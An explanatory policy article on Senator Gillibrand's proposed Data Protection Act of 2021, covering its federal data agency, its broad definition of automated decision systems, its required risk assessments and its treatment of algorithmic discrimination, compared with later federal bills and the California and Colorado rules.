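# Kirsten Gillibrand's Data Protection Act of 2021 and its rules for automated decisions

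## What was the Data Protection Act of 2021, and what became of it?

The Data Protection Act of 2021 was a U.S. Senate bill to create a Data Protection Agency, a federal regulator whose only job would have been to oversee how companies and public bodies handle personal data. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced it as S. 2134 on June 17, 2021, after reworking a bill she had introduced the year before. The Senate never voted on it. The Agency's work would have included overseeing automated decisions, in which software decides, or helps a person decide, who gets a loan, a job, an apartment or medical care. The bill listed the use of such software first among high-risk data practices, and the Agency would have had to prevent discrimination, among other harms.

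GovInfo's *Data Protection Act of 2021* (2021), the official record of the text as introduced, lists one cosponsor for Gillibrand's bill, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat from Ohio. That record covers only the day of introduction, but no other senator seems to have signed on later. BCLP's *Comparison of the CCPA & CPRA* (2022), a law firm's analysis from the following March, found no other cosponsors, and The Lobby's *Data Protection Act of 2021*, an unofficial tracker, counts two sponsors in all.

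### A country without a data protection agency

Congress has never passed a general privacy law, but it has passed many narrow ones, each covering a particular kind of record or business. The *Data Protection Act of 2021* (U.S. Senate, 2021) lists 23 entries under "Federal privacy laws", including statutes on credit reports, bank records, school records, telemarketing, cable television, genetic information and children's use of the internet. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also handles competition and consumer fraud, enforces several of these. Elsewhere it relies on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

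Gillibrand thought this arrangement had failed. In the press release that launched the bill, *Gillibrand Introduces New And Improved Consumer Watchdog Agency* (2021), her office described the United States as the only member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, without a data protection agency. The office accused the FTC of failing to enforce its own orders and of ignoring dozens of detailed complaints about tracking, profiling, marketing to children and discriminatory practices. It also cited Clearview AI, which had scraped more than three billion photos from the internet for a facial recognition database without any oversight.

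The release's main example was Facebook. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy agreement with the FTC, and data on more than 530 million of its users later turned up in a public database. Brown concluded that fines had become "part of the cost of doing business". But the example cannot show that the fine failed to change Facebook's behavior, because according to the release the breach happened sometime before August 2019, at about the time of the settlement or earlier. The settlement also weakens the example because it was itself a case of the FTC enforcing an order.

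Brown, who then chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wanted "a robust independent data protection agency like the CFPB". Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis, moving consumer protection from bank regulators with other priorities to a single agency dedicated to it. Gillibrand and Brown wanted to do the same for data protection.

### Three terms

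The bill defined a "data aggregator" as any person, company or government body that collects, uses or shares more than a trivial amount of personal data in or affecting interstate commerce, along with its related companies. The only exception was for individuals acting for purely non-commercial reasons. The definition went far beyond data brokers, the firms that buy and resell personal details, and could cover both Google and a dentist with an electronic patient list. BCLP noted that it had no size threshold of the kind California's privacy laws use.

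The bill defined "personal data" as electronic data that someone could reasonably link to a particular person, household or device. The definition included data that could reveal whether a person belongs to a protected class, the bill's term for characteristics such as race, sex, religion or disability. Inferring something about a person counted as collecting it. If a store analyzed a customer's purchases and inferred that she was pregnant, it would have collected that fact under the bill, even though she never disclosed it. This matters for automated systems because much of their output is inference.

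"Disparate impact" is a term from civil rights law. Suppose a lender's scoring formula never uses race but marks applicants down for living in certain zip codes, and as a result rejects Black applicants much more often than white applicants with the same ability to repay. The formula has a disparate impact whether or not anyone intended it. The bill used the phrase repeatedly, always distinguishing it from treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, but did not define it.

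### How the Agency would have worked

The President would have nominated a single director, with expertise in technology, data protection, civil rights, law and social science, to run the Agency for a five-year term, subject to Senate confirmation. The President could also have fired the director at any time, for any reason. The *Data Protection Act of 2021 (Gillibrand) Section-by-Section*, a guide from Gillibrand's office, attributes this to *Seila Law v. CFPB*, the 2020 case in which the Supreme Court struck down the job protection of the CFPB's single director. This power would have limited the Agency's independence, but the Agency could have funded itself through fees on large data handlers, paid into a separate fund at the Federal Reserve. It could also have testified to Congress without White House approval, and it would not have had to run cost-benefit analyses or send its rules to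 the President's budget office for review.

Most of the bill's substance would have come from the Agency's rules. The bill left it to the Agency to create rights to see, correct and delete personal data, and also ordered it to write rules on high-risk practices, privacy harms and what companies must disclose. Cosgrove's *A run down of US Sen. Gillibrand's proposed Data Protection Act* notes that the 2020 version also focused on setting up an agency, unlike other senators' privacy bills. A few prohibitions would have applied directly, including bans on unfair, deceptive, abusive or discriminatory handling of data and on re-identifying people from anonymized records. Much of the rest would have depended on who the director was.

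The Agency would have supervised large data aggregators most closely, meaning those with annual gross revenues above $25 million or with data on at least 50,000 people, households or devices a year. It could have demanded reports from these organizations and examined them periodically without first suspecting a violation. Few of them would have been technology companies. HR Policy Association's *Senate Privacy Reform Bill Covers HR Data* pointed out that the examinations would reach employers above the same thresholds, since personnel files are personal data too. For mergers involving a large data aggregator, or the transfer of data on 50,000 or more people, the Agency would have sent a report on the privacy implications to the FTC and the Justice Department, but it could not have blocked the deal itself.

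The U.S. Senate text of the bill would have given the new agency the FTC's power to write rules, issue guidelines and produce required studies under the listed privacy laws. The FTC would have kept its power to enforce those laws, along with all its powers under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which is not on the list and which contains the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. No FTC employee would have had to transfer. The new agency could also have enforced the FTC's own rules on personal data. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *U.S. Senators Reintroduce Privacy Legislation* (2021), a legal blog's summary, describes a broader transfer, with most of the FTC's privacy-related authority moving to the new agency.

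The act would have overridden state laws only where they conflicted with it, and a state law that protected people more would not have counted as conflicting. California could have kept its stricter rules and added to them. State attorneys general could also have sued to enforce the act. BCLP noted that the bill did not address whether individuals could sue.

### A new agency or a stronger FTC?

The supporters whom Gillibrand's office quoted were mostly privacy, consumer and civil rights groups, plus a few well-known academics. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, wanted a body dedicated to protecting personal data and ensuring fair data practices. Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the FTC's response to even the worst privacy violations "tepid". Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown,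 argued that older agencies and statutes "simply can't meet that challenge". Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, argued that bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration had been created in the twentieth century to keep an industrial economy under democratic control, and that the digital century needed its own.

The best argument against the bill is that none of this requires a new agency. The FTC already has investigators, case law and decades of experience with privacy cases. If it has too few staff, Congress can give it more money, and if it cannot fine a company for a first offense under its general power, Congress can amend its statute. A new agency would spend its first years hiring and writing procedures, and because the 2021 bill transferred no staff, it would have started without experienced people. A company accused of misusing data could also have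 faced the Agency, the FTC and a state attorney general over the same conduct, each with its own reading of "unfair". The SAFE DATA Act, a Republican privacy bill that also returned to the Senate in 2021, left enforcement with the FTC and the states.

Supporters answered that the FTC lacked will more than powers. Ed Mierzwinski of U.S. PIRG, a consumer group, said in Gillibrand's release that consumers need "a tough, independent cop" and that "The FTC is not that agency." If the FTC did fail to enforce orders it had already won, a larger budget or wider authority might not change that. An agency with one mission at least could not neglect privacy in favor of something else. This point about attention is fair, but it does not answer the objection about overlap. The bill could have avoided that overlap by moving the FTC's privacy enforcement to the new agency along with its rulemaking.

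A separate agency would not have been safe from politics either. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies that design AI chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs could be breaking the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the FTC cited Colorado's law against AI discrimination as an example of something that might expose a company to federal liability. People who supported the 2021 bill for its civil rights provisions could take this as proof that the FTC is the wrong agency to enforce them, but a director whom the President can fire at will could make the same change in policy more quickly, with no other commissioners to persuade.

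### What became of it

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Gillibrand introduced it, and it never left the committee. TechCrunch wrote in June 2021 that the bill was unlikely to go anywhere without more bipartisan interest. The bill lapsed on January 3, 2023, when the 117th Congress ended. Online trackers can be misleading about its status. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Act of 2021* labels the bill "rejected", which here means only that it expired, and The Lobby still marks it "Active".

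Gillibrand argued for her proposed agency again in a February 2024 op-ed for *The Hill*. The agency would set and enforce rules to limit data breaches and fight scams, including those that use AI, according to a summary of the piece by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals (*Op-ed*, 2024). On September 25 of that year, she introduced a Data Protection Act of 2024, S. 5170, according to LegiPlex's *Kirsten Gillibrand 2023-2024 Regular Session*. The bill had almost no chance of passing because barely three months remained in that Congress.

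The latest attempt came on September 30, 2026. Targeted News Service carried the announcement under a headline about protecting Americans' data from "Big Tech And AI Companies". The proposal has changed little. *Gillibrand renews push for federal data privacy agency* (2026), a local news report, describes the same $25 million and 50,000-person thresholds, the same plan for the Agency to write the rules on access and deletion, and a mandate to study how data practices affect civil rights. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America, which supported the 2021 bill, backed it again. Gillibrand's office called this a reintroduction, but the text it posted was a discussion draft without a bill number, and its announcement named no Republican sponsor.

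Her other work on AI in 2026 has focused more on national security than on consumer data. In June she introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. According to *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to target or launch nuclear weapons or to conduct domestic mass surveillance, and from developing fully autonomous offensive weapons. In August she led four Democratic colleagues in a letter to the Trump administration about its handling of the most advanced AI models. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), also from her office, criticizes unpredictable decisions and opaque standards for judging whether a model endangers national security.

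Members of Congress have continued to introduce privacy bills. In March 2026 a House bill proposed rights of access, correction, deletion and portability that were broader than those in many state laws. *House bill sets up new clash over federal privacy rules* (Biometric Update, 2026) quotes Amanda Beckham of the advocacy group Free Press Action, who found it "unbelievable" that the country still had no comprehensive federal standard. A month later John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the *SECURE Data Act* (2026) in the House, and House Republicans paired it with a bill on financial data. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the two bills as an attempt to set a single federal standard that the FTC and the states would enforce, with no right for individuals to sue.

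That is close to the opposite of Gillibrand's plan, which would have created a new regulator and let states pass stricter privacy laws than the federal one. Fitzgerald, who had urged Congress to pass the 2021 bill, testified on the SECURE Data Act before a House subcommittee. Fitzgerald's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* begins from broad bipartisan agreement that Americans need stronger privacy protection. There has been no such agreement on who should provide it, and in October 2026 Gillibrand's agency was still a proposal.

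## Which automated systems would the bill have covered, and what would it have required?

Under section 2(3) of the bill's U.S. Senate text, an automated decision system is any "computational process" that "makes a decision, or facilitates human decision making". The definition lists machine learning, statistics and other AI techniques only as examples, so a system would not have had to learn from data to be covered. A few lines of code that reject every loan applicant whose income is below a fixed amount would have qualified.

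The word "facilitates" extends the definition, with good reason, to software that only helps a person decide. If a recruiter receives 400 applications, has software rank them, and reads only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 380 people, even though the recruiter makes the final choice. A definition limited to fully automated decisions would not cover that software.

The definition also did not require a decision to have a minimum effect, or even to be about a person, which is harder to defend. Read literally, it would have covered a program that tells a bakery how much flour to order.

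### The eleven high-risk practices

The definition mattered mainly because a longer one, in section 2(11), relied on it. An action by a data aggregator would have been a "high-risk data practice" if it involved any one of these:

- (A) using an automated decision system;
- (B) processing data in a way that involves a person's protected class, income or assets, criminal record, citizenship, health, psychological state or similar traits, or a proxy for any of them;
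- (C) systematically processing publicly accessible data on a large scale;
- (D) using new technologies in a way that causes or materially contributes to privacy harm;
- (E) deciding on someone's access to a product, service, opportunity or benefit, based "to any extent" on an automated decision system;
- (F) profiling people on a large scale;
- (G) using biometric information to identify someone, except for one-to-one checks such as unlocking a phone;
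- (H) combining or matching personal data from multiple sources;
- (I) processing a person's precise location, meaning within a radius of 1,850 feet;
- (J) processing the data of children and teens under 17, or of other vulnerable people such as the elderly;
- (K) consumer scoring, or other business practices that bear on a person's eligibility for employment, credit, insurance, housing, education, professional certification or health care.

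Only item (D) depends on harm. Item (A) is so broad that it makes (E) and (F) redundant. Any decision under (E) already involves an automated decision system, and so does any profiling under (F), because the bill defined profiling as using such a system to infer, predict or evaluate information about a person or group.

Item (A) does not require the system to use personal data. The bakery is a data aggregator because it keeps a customer list, so its flour program would have counted as a high-risk data practice even though the program never uses the list. The Agency probably could not have done much about the program, since its specific power to write rules on high-risk practices was limited to those connected with personal data.

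Items (C) and (K) broaden the bill's coverage. Item (K) does not mention automation, so it could reach a landlord who checks tenants' references by hand. Item (C) requires the processing of personal data but does not require a decision, and the bill's definition of processing includes collecting and storing data. The bill never defined "large scale", which leaves the scope of (C) and (F) unclear.

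### Four hard cases

No court or agency ever had to interpret these definitions, so what follows is one reading of the text. The proposed Agency might have read it differently.

If an office manager sorted a spreadsheet of job applicants by years of experience and called the first ten, (A), (E) and (K) would apply, because sorting is a computational process that helps the manager decide. They would apply however simple the formula was. If the manager sorted the applications by hand, (A) and (E) would not apply, but (K) probably still would.

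The bill would have covered both the credit bureau that calculates a credit score and the lender that buys it. The bureau combines records from several sources (H), handles data on people's finances (B), profiles them on a large scale (F) and scores consumers (K). The lender would have fallen under (A) and (E), even if its loan officers gave the score little weight, because (E) applies to decisions based to any extent on an automated system.

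A city that uses software to flag benefits applications for a caseworker to examine could be a data aggregator, like any company, because section 2(15) counts government bodies as persons. Its use of the data would have to affect interstate commerce, but courts usually interpret that test broadly. The software has to meet only one item, and it falls under (A), under (B) because of the applicants' incomes, and under (E), which explicitly names benefits. Item (K) fits less well because it refers to "business practices" and does not list public benefits.

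The fourth case is a company that trains a language model on public web pages. These pages contain many names, biographies and photographs, so downloading them in bulk looks like the systematic processing of publicly accessible data under (C). On this reading, the training is a high-risk practice even before anyone uses the model, and so is building a search engine. University labs would also be covered, since the bill's exception for non-commercial work applied only to individuals.

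Whether the finished model counts as an automated decision system depends on its use. An employer who has a chatbot compare résumés is using such a system. It is less clear whether the developer is "using" one just by offering a chatbot that other people consult before making decisions.

### What the two studies had to contain

The bill defined two studies of high-risk practices. The first, the risk assessment, examines a practice and how it was developed, including its design and training data, for the likelihood and severity of risks to accuracy, bias, discrimination and privacy harms. Under section 2(13) it had to contain at least:

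- a detailed description of the practice, covering its design and methods, its data, the characteristics of its training data, and its purpose;
- a weighing of benefits and costs in light of that purpose, including possible unintended consequences;
- an assessment of the risks of privacy harm and of inaccurate, biased or discriminatory decisions;
- the decision to accept, reject or reduce those risks, and the safeguards the organization will use.

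In the study's weighing of benefits and costs, the organization had to consider whether it keeps its use of data to a minimum, how and for how long it stores the data and the results, and who receives the results. It also had to consider what people can find out about the practice and how far they can see, correct or object to its results, but the bill did not require it to give them any of this access.

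The impact evaluation, in section 2(12), would have taken place after the practice was in use. It would have had to assess accuracy, privacy harms and disparate impacts on protected classes, check whether the safeguards in any earlier risk assessment had worked, and recommend further ones. Linking the two studies is a good feature, because an organization that promised in its risk assessment that a human would check every rejection would later have had to report whether the checks made a difference.

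The definitions did not require an independent assessor, so an organization could have assessed itself. They also set no level of risk at which a practice had to stop. Because "accept" was one of the permitted decisions, a company could have described a serious risk of bias, accepted it, and still produced a complete risk assessment. Addressing the consequences would have been left to other parts of the bill, including its ban on discriminatory practices.

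### Who would have had to carry them out?

The bill defined both studies, but no provision required an organization to carry out either one. A law firm's alert by Kagan, *US Data Protection Act Would Create a Federal Data Privacy Oversight Agency*, treats both as requirements for anyone who processes high-risk data, which goes further than the text. The section-by-section guide from Senator Gillibrand's office is more accurate in listing both among the things that the Agency "will require and oversee".

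Three provisions would have let the Agency do so. One, Section 9(c)(4), would have made "requiring and overseeing" the studies a primary function of the Agency, with risk assessments beforehand and impact evaluations afterwards. Another, Section 10(b)(2), would have required the Agency to write rules identifying high-risk practices. Those rules "may include requirements for the purpose of auditing, preventing, or restricting" the practices, so audit requirements were optional.

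The third provision, section 11(b)(4), would have let the Agency require the studies when it supervised large data aggregators. This route would have been quicker because the Agency could have used it on one company at a time, but it would not have reached smaller organizations. Rules under section 10 could have applied to data aggregators of any size and to the service providers that handle data for them.

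On the day the bill became law, no one would have had to give the Agency a study. Once the Agency had made a rule, breaking it would have been unlawful, with penalties of up to $5,000 a day, or up to $1 million a day for a knowing violation. But the bill set no deadline for the rules. A director who opposed such rules could have put them off for years, and proving the delay illegal would have been hard.

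The bill also set no schedule for repeating either study. It allowed "periodic" reports and examinations of large data aggregators but did not define the period. This is a weakness for systems that change, since an evaluation of last year's hiring software may reveal little about the current version.

The bill did not require anyone to publish the studies either, though the Agency would have had to publish other material. This included its twice-yearly reports to Congress, complaints from the public with personal data removed, and a list of data aggregators that handle the data of more than 10,000 people or households. The Agency could have used its power to write rules on "transparency about business practices" to make companies publish their studies, or at least summaries.

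### An employer that ranks applicants

An employer with $40 million in annual revenue might rank job applicants with software trained on its past hires. Its revenue would have made it a large data aggregator under the bill, so the Agency could have required both studies through supervision, without waiting for a general rule.

Items (A), (E) and (K) clearly apply. Item (F) applies if the employer receives enough applications to count as "large scale". Item (B) applies if the software uses protected traits or proxies for them, and résumés contain many possible proxies, such as a women's college or a gap of several years in employment. Item (D) may also apply if the software is a "new technology" and contributes to rejections, because the bill counted an adverse hiring decision as a privacy harm.

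The risk assessment would describe how the software scores a résumé and which past hires it learned from. Suppose most of them were men. The employer would have to record this as a characteristic of the training data and consider whether the software might mark women down for differing from earlier employees. The assessment would also list the benefits, such as fewer hours spent reading résumés, and cover how long the employer keeps the scores, who sees them, and whether applicants can find out that software ranked them. Finally, the employer would state what it had decided to do, such as removing certain information from the résumés and having a recruiter read a random sample of the low-ranked ones.

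Suppose that in the first year 600 men and 400 women apply, and the software shortlists 120 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact evaluation would show that the software shortlisted men at twice the rate of women, 20 percent compared with 10 percent. It would also have to assess whether the safeguards had worked. If the recruiter's sample turned up many qualified women with low scores, the evaluation might recommend retraining the software or dropping it.

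Accuracy would be harder to report. The software could be very accurate at predicting whom the employer would have hired in the past, but if those choices were biased, it would repeat the bias. The employer could instead compare scores with later job performance, but only for the people it hired, so it would learn almost nothing about the applicants it wrongly rejected. The bill did not define accuracy, so the Agency would have had to say which kind to report.

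### Did the definition cover too much?

Kagan rightly called the definition of a high-risk practice "very broad", since nearly every organization with a computer uses software that helps people make decisions. If the Agency had required assessments of every practice on the list from data aggregators of every size, small businesses would have submitted assessments of their appointment software, and the Agency's staff would have had trouble finding the ones that mattered.

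Supporters could reply that the list only set out where the Agency might act. Section 10(b)(4)(B) allowed the Agency to limit a rule to a subcategory of data aggregators that it defined itself. It could have started with large employers that use software to screen applicants, for example. The Agency could also have adjusted its rules as technology changed, without going back to Congress.

This resolves the worry about paperwork but leaves the most important choice to the director. The bill already contained a narrower trigger. Items (E) and (K) cover most of the decisions people worry about, including jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Without item (A), the list would still have covered all four hard cases and the $40 million employer, but not the bakery's flour program.

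Later versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, led by Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, center on a test of this kind. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) also defines automated decision systems broadly, although it excludes "passive computing infrastructure" such as web hosting and data storage. But the duty to assess depends on whether a "critical decision" is involved, meaning one that has a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a consumer's life and relates to the cost, terms or availability of things like education, employment, utilities, financial services, healthcare or housing. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) used the same test.

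Wyden's 2025 bill also has stricter requirements for the studies. The FTC would have two years to write rules requiring assessments before and after deployment, and the rules would take effect two years after that. Companies would send the FTC a summary before using a new system and another every year. But the bill has a higher size threshold, so it probably wouldn't cover the $40 million employer. It mainly covers companies that use such systems and have more than $50 million in average annual receipts or more than $250 million in equity value, and companies that use data on more than a million people for such systems. LegiScan's *US SB2164* (2025) shows no action on the bill since its referral to committee on the day it was introduced.

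### The rules in California and Colorado

California and Colorado have gone further than Congress, with new rules on automated decisions that apply from January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two sets of rules.

California's rules cover a system only if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This standard is close to the opposite of the bill's term, "facilitates". The rules also apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, such as those with more than about $28 million in revenue, so they would not cover a city's benefits screening.

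The $40 million employer is large enough for California's rules to cover it, but they do not apply if a recruiter properly reviews every ranked application. If the recruiter reads only the top 20, the software has arguably rejected everyone else without human involvement. Even then, the employer would not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only to assess ability to do the job and the software does not unlawfully discriminate.

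In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring impact assessments for "high-risk" AI systems, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 while a lawsuit was pending, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The governor signed a replacement on May 14. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law drops the impact assessments. A pending challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

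The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), starts almost as broadly as the 2021 bill. Its definition of automated decision-making technology includes anything that processes personal data to produce output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. But the law excludes calculators, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning, so it does not cover the office manager's sorted list. The decision must also concern one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. Finally, the output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

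The law lists ranking as an example of such influence and has no size threshold, so it would cover the $40 million employer if it does business in Colorado. The employer would have to notify applicants that it uses the software. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain the software's role and how to exercise the right to correct wrong data. The applicant could also ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". None of this would produce the comparison of men's and women's shortlisting rates that the 2021 bill's impact evaluation called for, so the employer might never check for a pattern in its rejections.

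Unlike in California, human review does not automatically exempt a system from the Colorado law. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that a company might still argue that its software has no material influence if a reviewer looks at every output alongside the inputs and exercises independent judgment. The state's attorney general is writing rules that include a presumption about when software has such influence. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute. Crenshaw also wanted businesses to have at least twelve months after publication of the final rules before any obligations begin. The October draft kept the effective date of January 1, 2027.

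## How would the bill have dealt with discrimination by algorithms?

The bill treated discrimination as a kind of privacy harm. Section 2(18) of the U.S. Senate text defined a privacy harm as an actual or potential adverse consequence that the handling of personal data causes "in whole or in part". Paragraph (E) listed discrimination as an example, including both disparate impact and differential treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Section 9(a) made it part of the Agency's purpose to prevent, remedy and reduce both kinds.

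The best-known federal civil rights laws each cover an area of life, such as employment, housing or credit. The bill instead covered the processing of personal data. Suppose an online store uses software that sets a price for each customer and charges more in mostly Black neighborhoods. The store isn't hiring, renting or lending, but it is processing personal data, so the Agency could have stepped in.

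The bill did not make something illegal by calling it a privacy harm. The Agency would first have had to write rules identifying the practices that cause such harms, and those rules could have restricted the practices. The bill's only general ban on discrimination that would have applied without such rules was a short clause in section 12(2).

### Who counted as a protected class?

Section 2(21) covered a person's or group's actual or perceived race, color, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, gender, gender identity or expression, sexual orientation, familial status, biometric information, genetic information or disability. Because the list included perceived traits, if an advertising system inferred from a woman's surname that she was Latina and hid a job ad from her, the bill would have protected her even if the inference was wrong.

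The list of protected classes omits age. This is odd, because the bill elsewhere names the elderly among the vulnerable people whose data is high-risk to process, and federal law already bans age discrimination in lending and against workers aged 40 and over. Hiring software that marks down anyone who graduated before 1990 would shut out older applicants, but under the bill this would not have counted as a disparate impact on a protected class.

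The Agency might still have had authority over that software, since the definition of privacy harm also included adverse hiring decisions and some violations of federal civil rights laws. But the impact evaluation, the bill's study of a practice already in use, only had to measure disparate impacts by protected class, so an employer could have completed one without checking how its software treated people over 50.

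### The Office of Civil Rights and the research unit

Section 5(b) would have required the director to set up an Office of Civil Rights. The office would have enforced the act to keep data handling "fair, equitable, and non-discriminatory in treatment and effect", worked with companies and civil rights groups on compliance, consulted affected communities, and reported to Congress every year. A separate research unit would have studied automated decision systems, including those that discriminate through proxies such as zip codes. It would also have examined government agencies' use of personal data and their contracts with data aggregators.

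Under section 4(c), the director could not have reorganized or renamed these units except as section 5 allowed. The drafters had reason to worry about this because in 2018 Mick Mulvaney, then acting director of the CFPB, moved its fair lending office into his own office and took away its enforcement role. The bill also required the director to give the units sufficient staff, but it set no minimum. It did not protect the head of the civil rights office from being fired, so a hostile director could have kept the office open and appointed someone who brought no cases.

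The office would also have had to promote data practices that "affirmatively further" equal opportunity. The phrase comes from the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which requires the federal housing department to run its programs "affirmatively to further" fair housing. Courts have read this as a duty to do more than avoid discriminating, and administrations have disagreed for years about how much more it requires. The bill did not define the phrase. In credit scoring, it might have meant encouraging lenders to count on-time rent payments, so that people who have never had a loan or a credit card could get a score.

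The duty fell on the Agency, but section 10(b)(2)(C) allowed it to write rules with the same aim for companies. The guide from Senator Gillibrand's office goes a little further than the bill. It says the Agency's purpose included reducing data processing that has the effect of "depriving equal opportunity", a phrase that does not appear in section 9(a).

### How large a gap would have counted?

Suppose software screens 100 job applicants from each of two groups and advances 30 from the first and 18 from the second. The selection rates are 30 percent and 18 percent, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.6.

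Federal agencies usually test for disparate impact in employment with the four-fifths guideline, which is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted the Uniform Guidelines with three other agencies in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate, agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact. The software's ratio of 0.6 fails this test. To reach 0.8, it would have had to advance 24 people from the second group instead of 18.

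The guideline is a rule of thumb that ignores sample size. If the software were equally likely to advance people from either group, chance alone would still produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same two rates, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance would almost never produce such a gap. The guideline can also miss real differences. Software that advances 50 percent of one group and 45 percent of another passes with a ratio of 0.9, even if it has screened 10,000 people from each group and the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. For these reasons, the guidelines also allow statistical tests.

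The size of the disparity also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. The software in the example rejected 70 people from the first group and 82 from the second, so it rejected the second group only about 1.17 times as often. The four-fifths calculation does not apply straightforwardly to software that flags benefits applicants for a fraud check, where being selected is bad for the applicant.

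The bill set no ratio, statistical test or minimum sample size for identifying discrimination. The Agency could have chosen different tests for hiring, lending and benefits, which would have been sensible because one ratio would not suit all three. Until it did, a company that measured a ratio of 0.6, or even 0.9, might not have known whether it had broken the law.

The four-fifths guideline may not last much longer. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines for its review. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The plan would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines, according to the EEOC's summary.

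### A ban without a definition

The ban in section 12(2) covered "discriminatory acts or practices" in handling personal data, but the bill did not define "discriminatory". The Agency could have argued that the word included disparate impact, since the definition of privacy harm and the Agency's statement of purpose both did. A company could have replied that Congress mentioned disparate impact in those places but left it out of the ban. The Agency probably had the better argument, because the bill also required courts to defer to the Agency's reasonable interpretations.

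The lack of a defense is a bigger problem. Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, a disparate-impact case has three steps. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets them out:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
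3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In the example, the rejected applicants would point to the 0.6 ratio and to the software that produced it. The employer might answer with a study showing that people with high scores do better work. The applicants could then show that the software predicts performance just as well when it ignores gaps in employment, and that ignoring them shrinks the difference between the groups.

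The 2021 bill contained none of these steps, although Brown's 2020 draft had set out tests for discrimination. Read strictly, the bill could have made a lender liable for an accurate credit model simply because one group had lower incomes than another. The Agency could have added a business-necessity defense by rule, and it probably would have had to. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims but warned of "serious constitutional questions" if liability rested on a statistical gap alone.

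### Penalties and deleted algorithms

The bill set maximum penalties for each day a violation continued, depending on how culpable the violator was. It tripled them for violations involving the data of children under 13.

| Type of violation | Maximum per day | With data of children under 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Reckless | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Knowing | $1 million | $3 million |

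An ordinary violation that lasted a year could have cost up to about $1.8 million, and a knowing one up to $365 million. The Agency or a court would have had to consider the violator's finances and good faith, the severity of the harm and any earlier violations. The money would have gone into a fund that paid victims first.

These sums are large for most employers but not for the largest technology companies. At $1 million a day, a single knowing violation would have had to last more than 13 years to match Facebook's $5 billion settlement. The Agency might have raised the total by counting several violations, but the bill did not explain how to count them.

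Disgorgement, an order to give up what a company gained by breaking the law, could have hurt such companies more than a fine. Section 13(e) extended it beyond revenue to data and technologies "attributable to a violation", including automated decision systems, data sets and algorithms. A company that could afford a fine might therefore have lost a model that its whole product depended on.

The FTC was already making companies delete algorithms. In January 2021, five months before Gillibrand introduced the bill, it announced a settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete users' photos and the models it had built with them. The FTC obtained a similar order in 2022 against the company formerly called Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without proper parental consent. A 2024 order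 required Avast, an antivirus company, to delete algorithms derived from customers' browsing histories.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid is the closest to the bill's civil rights aims. In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and said that false matches were more likely in stores in Black and Asian neighborhoods. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. The FTC brought the case under its general power over unfair practices, without a statute that mentions algorithms or disparate impact.

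All four companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could force a company to destroy a model. The bill would have given this existing remedy a firmer legal basis by expressly granting the Agency and the courts the power to order it.

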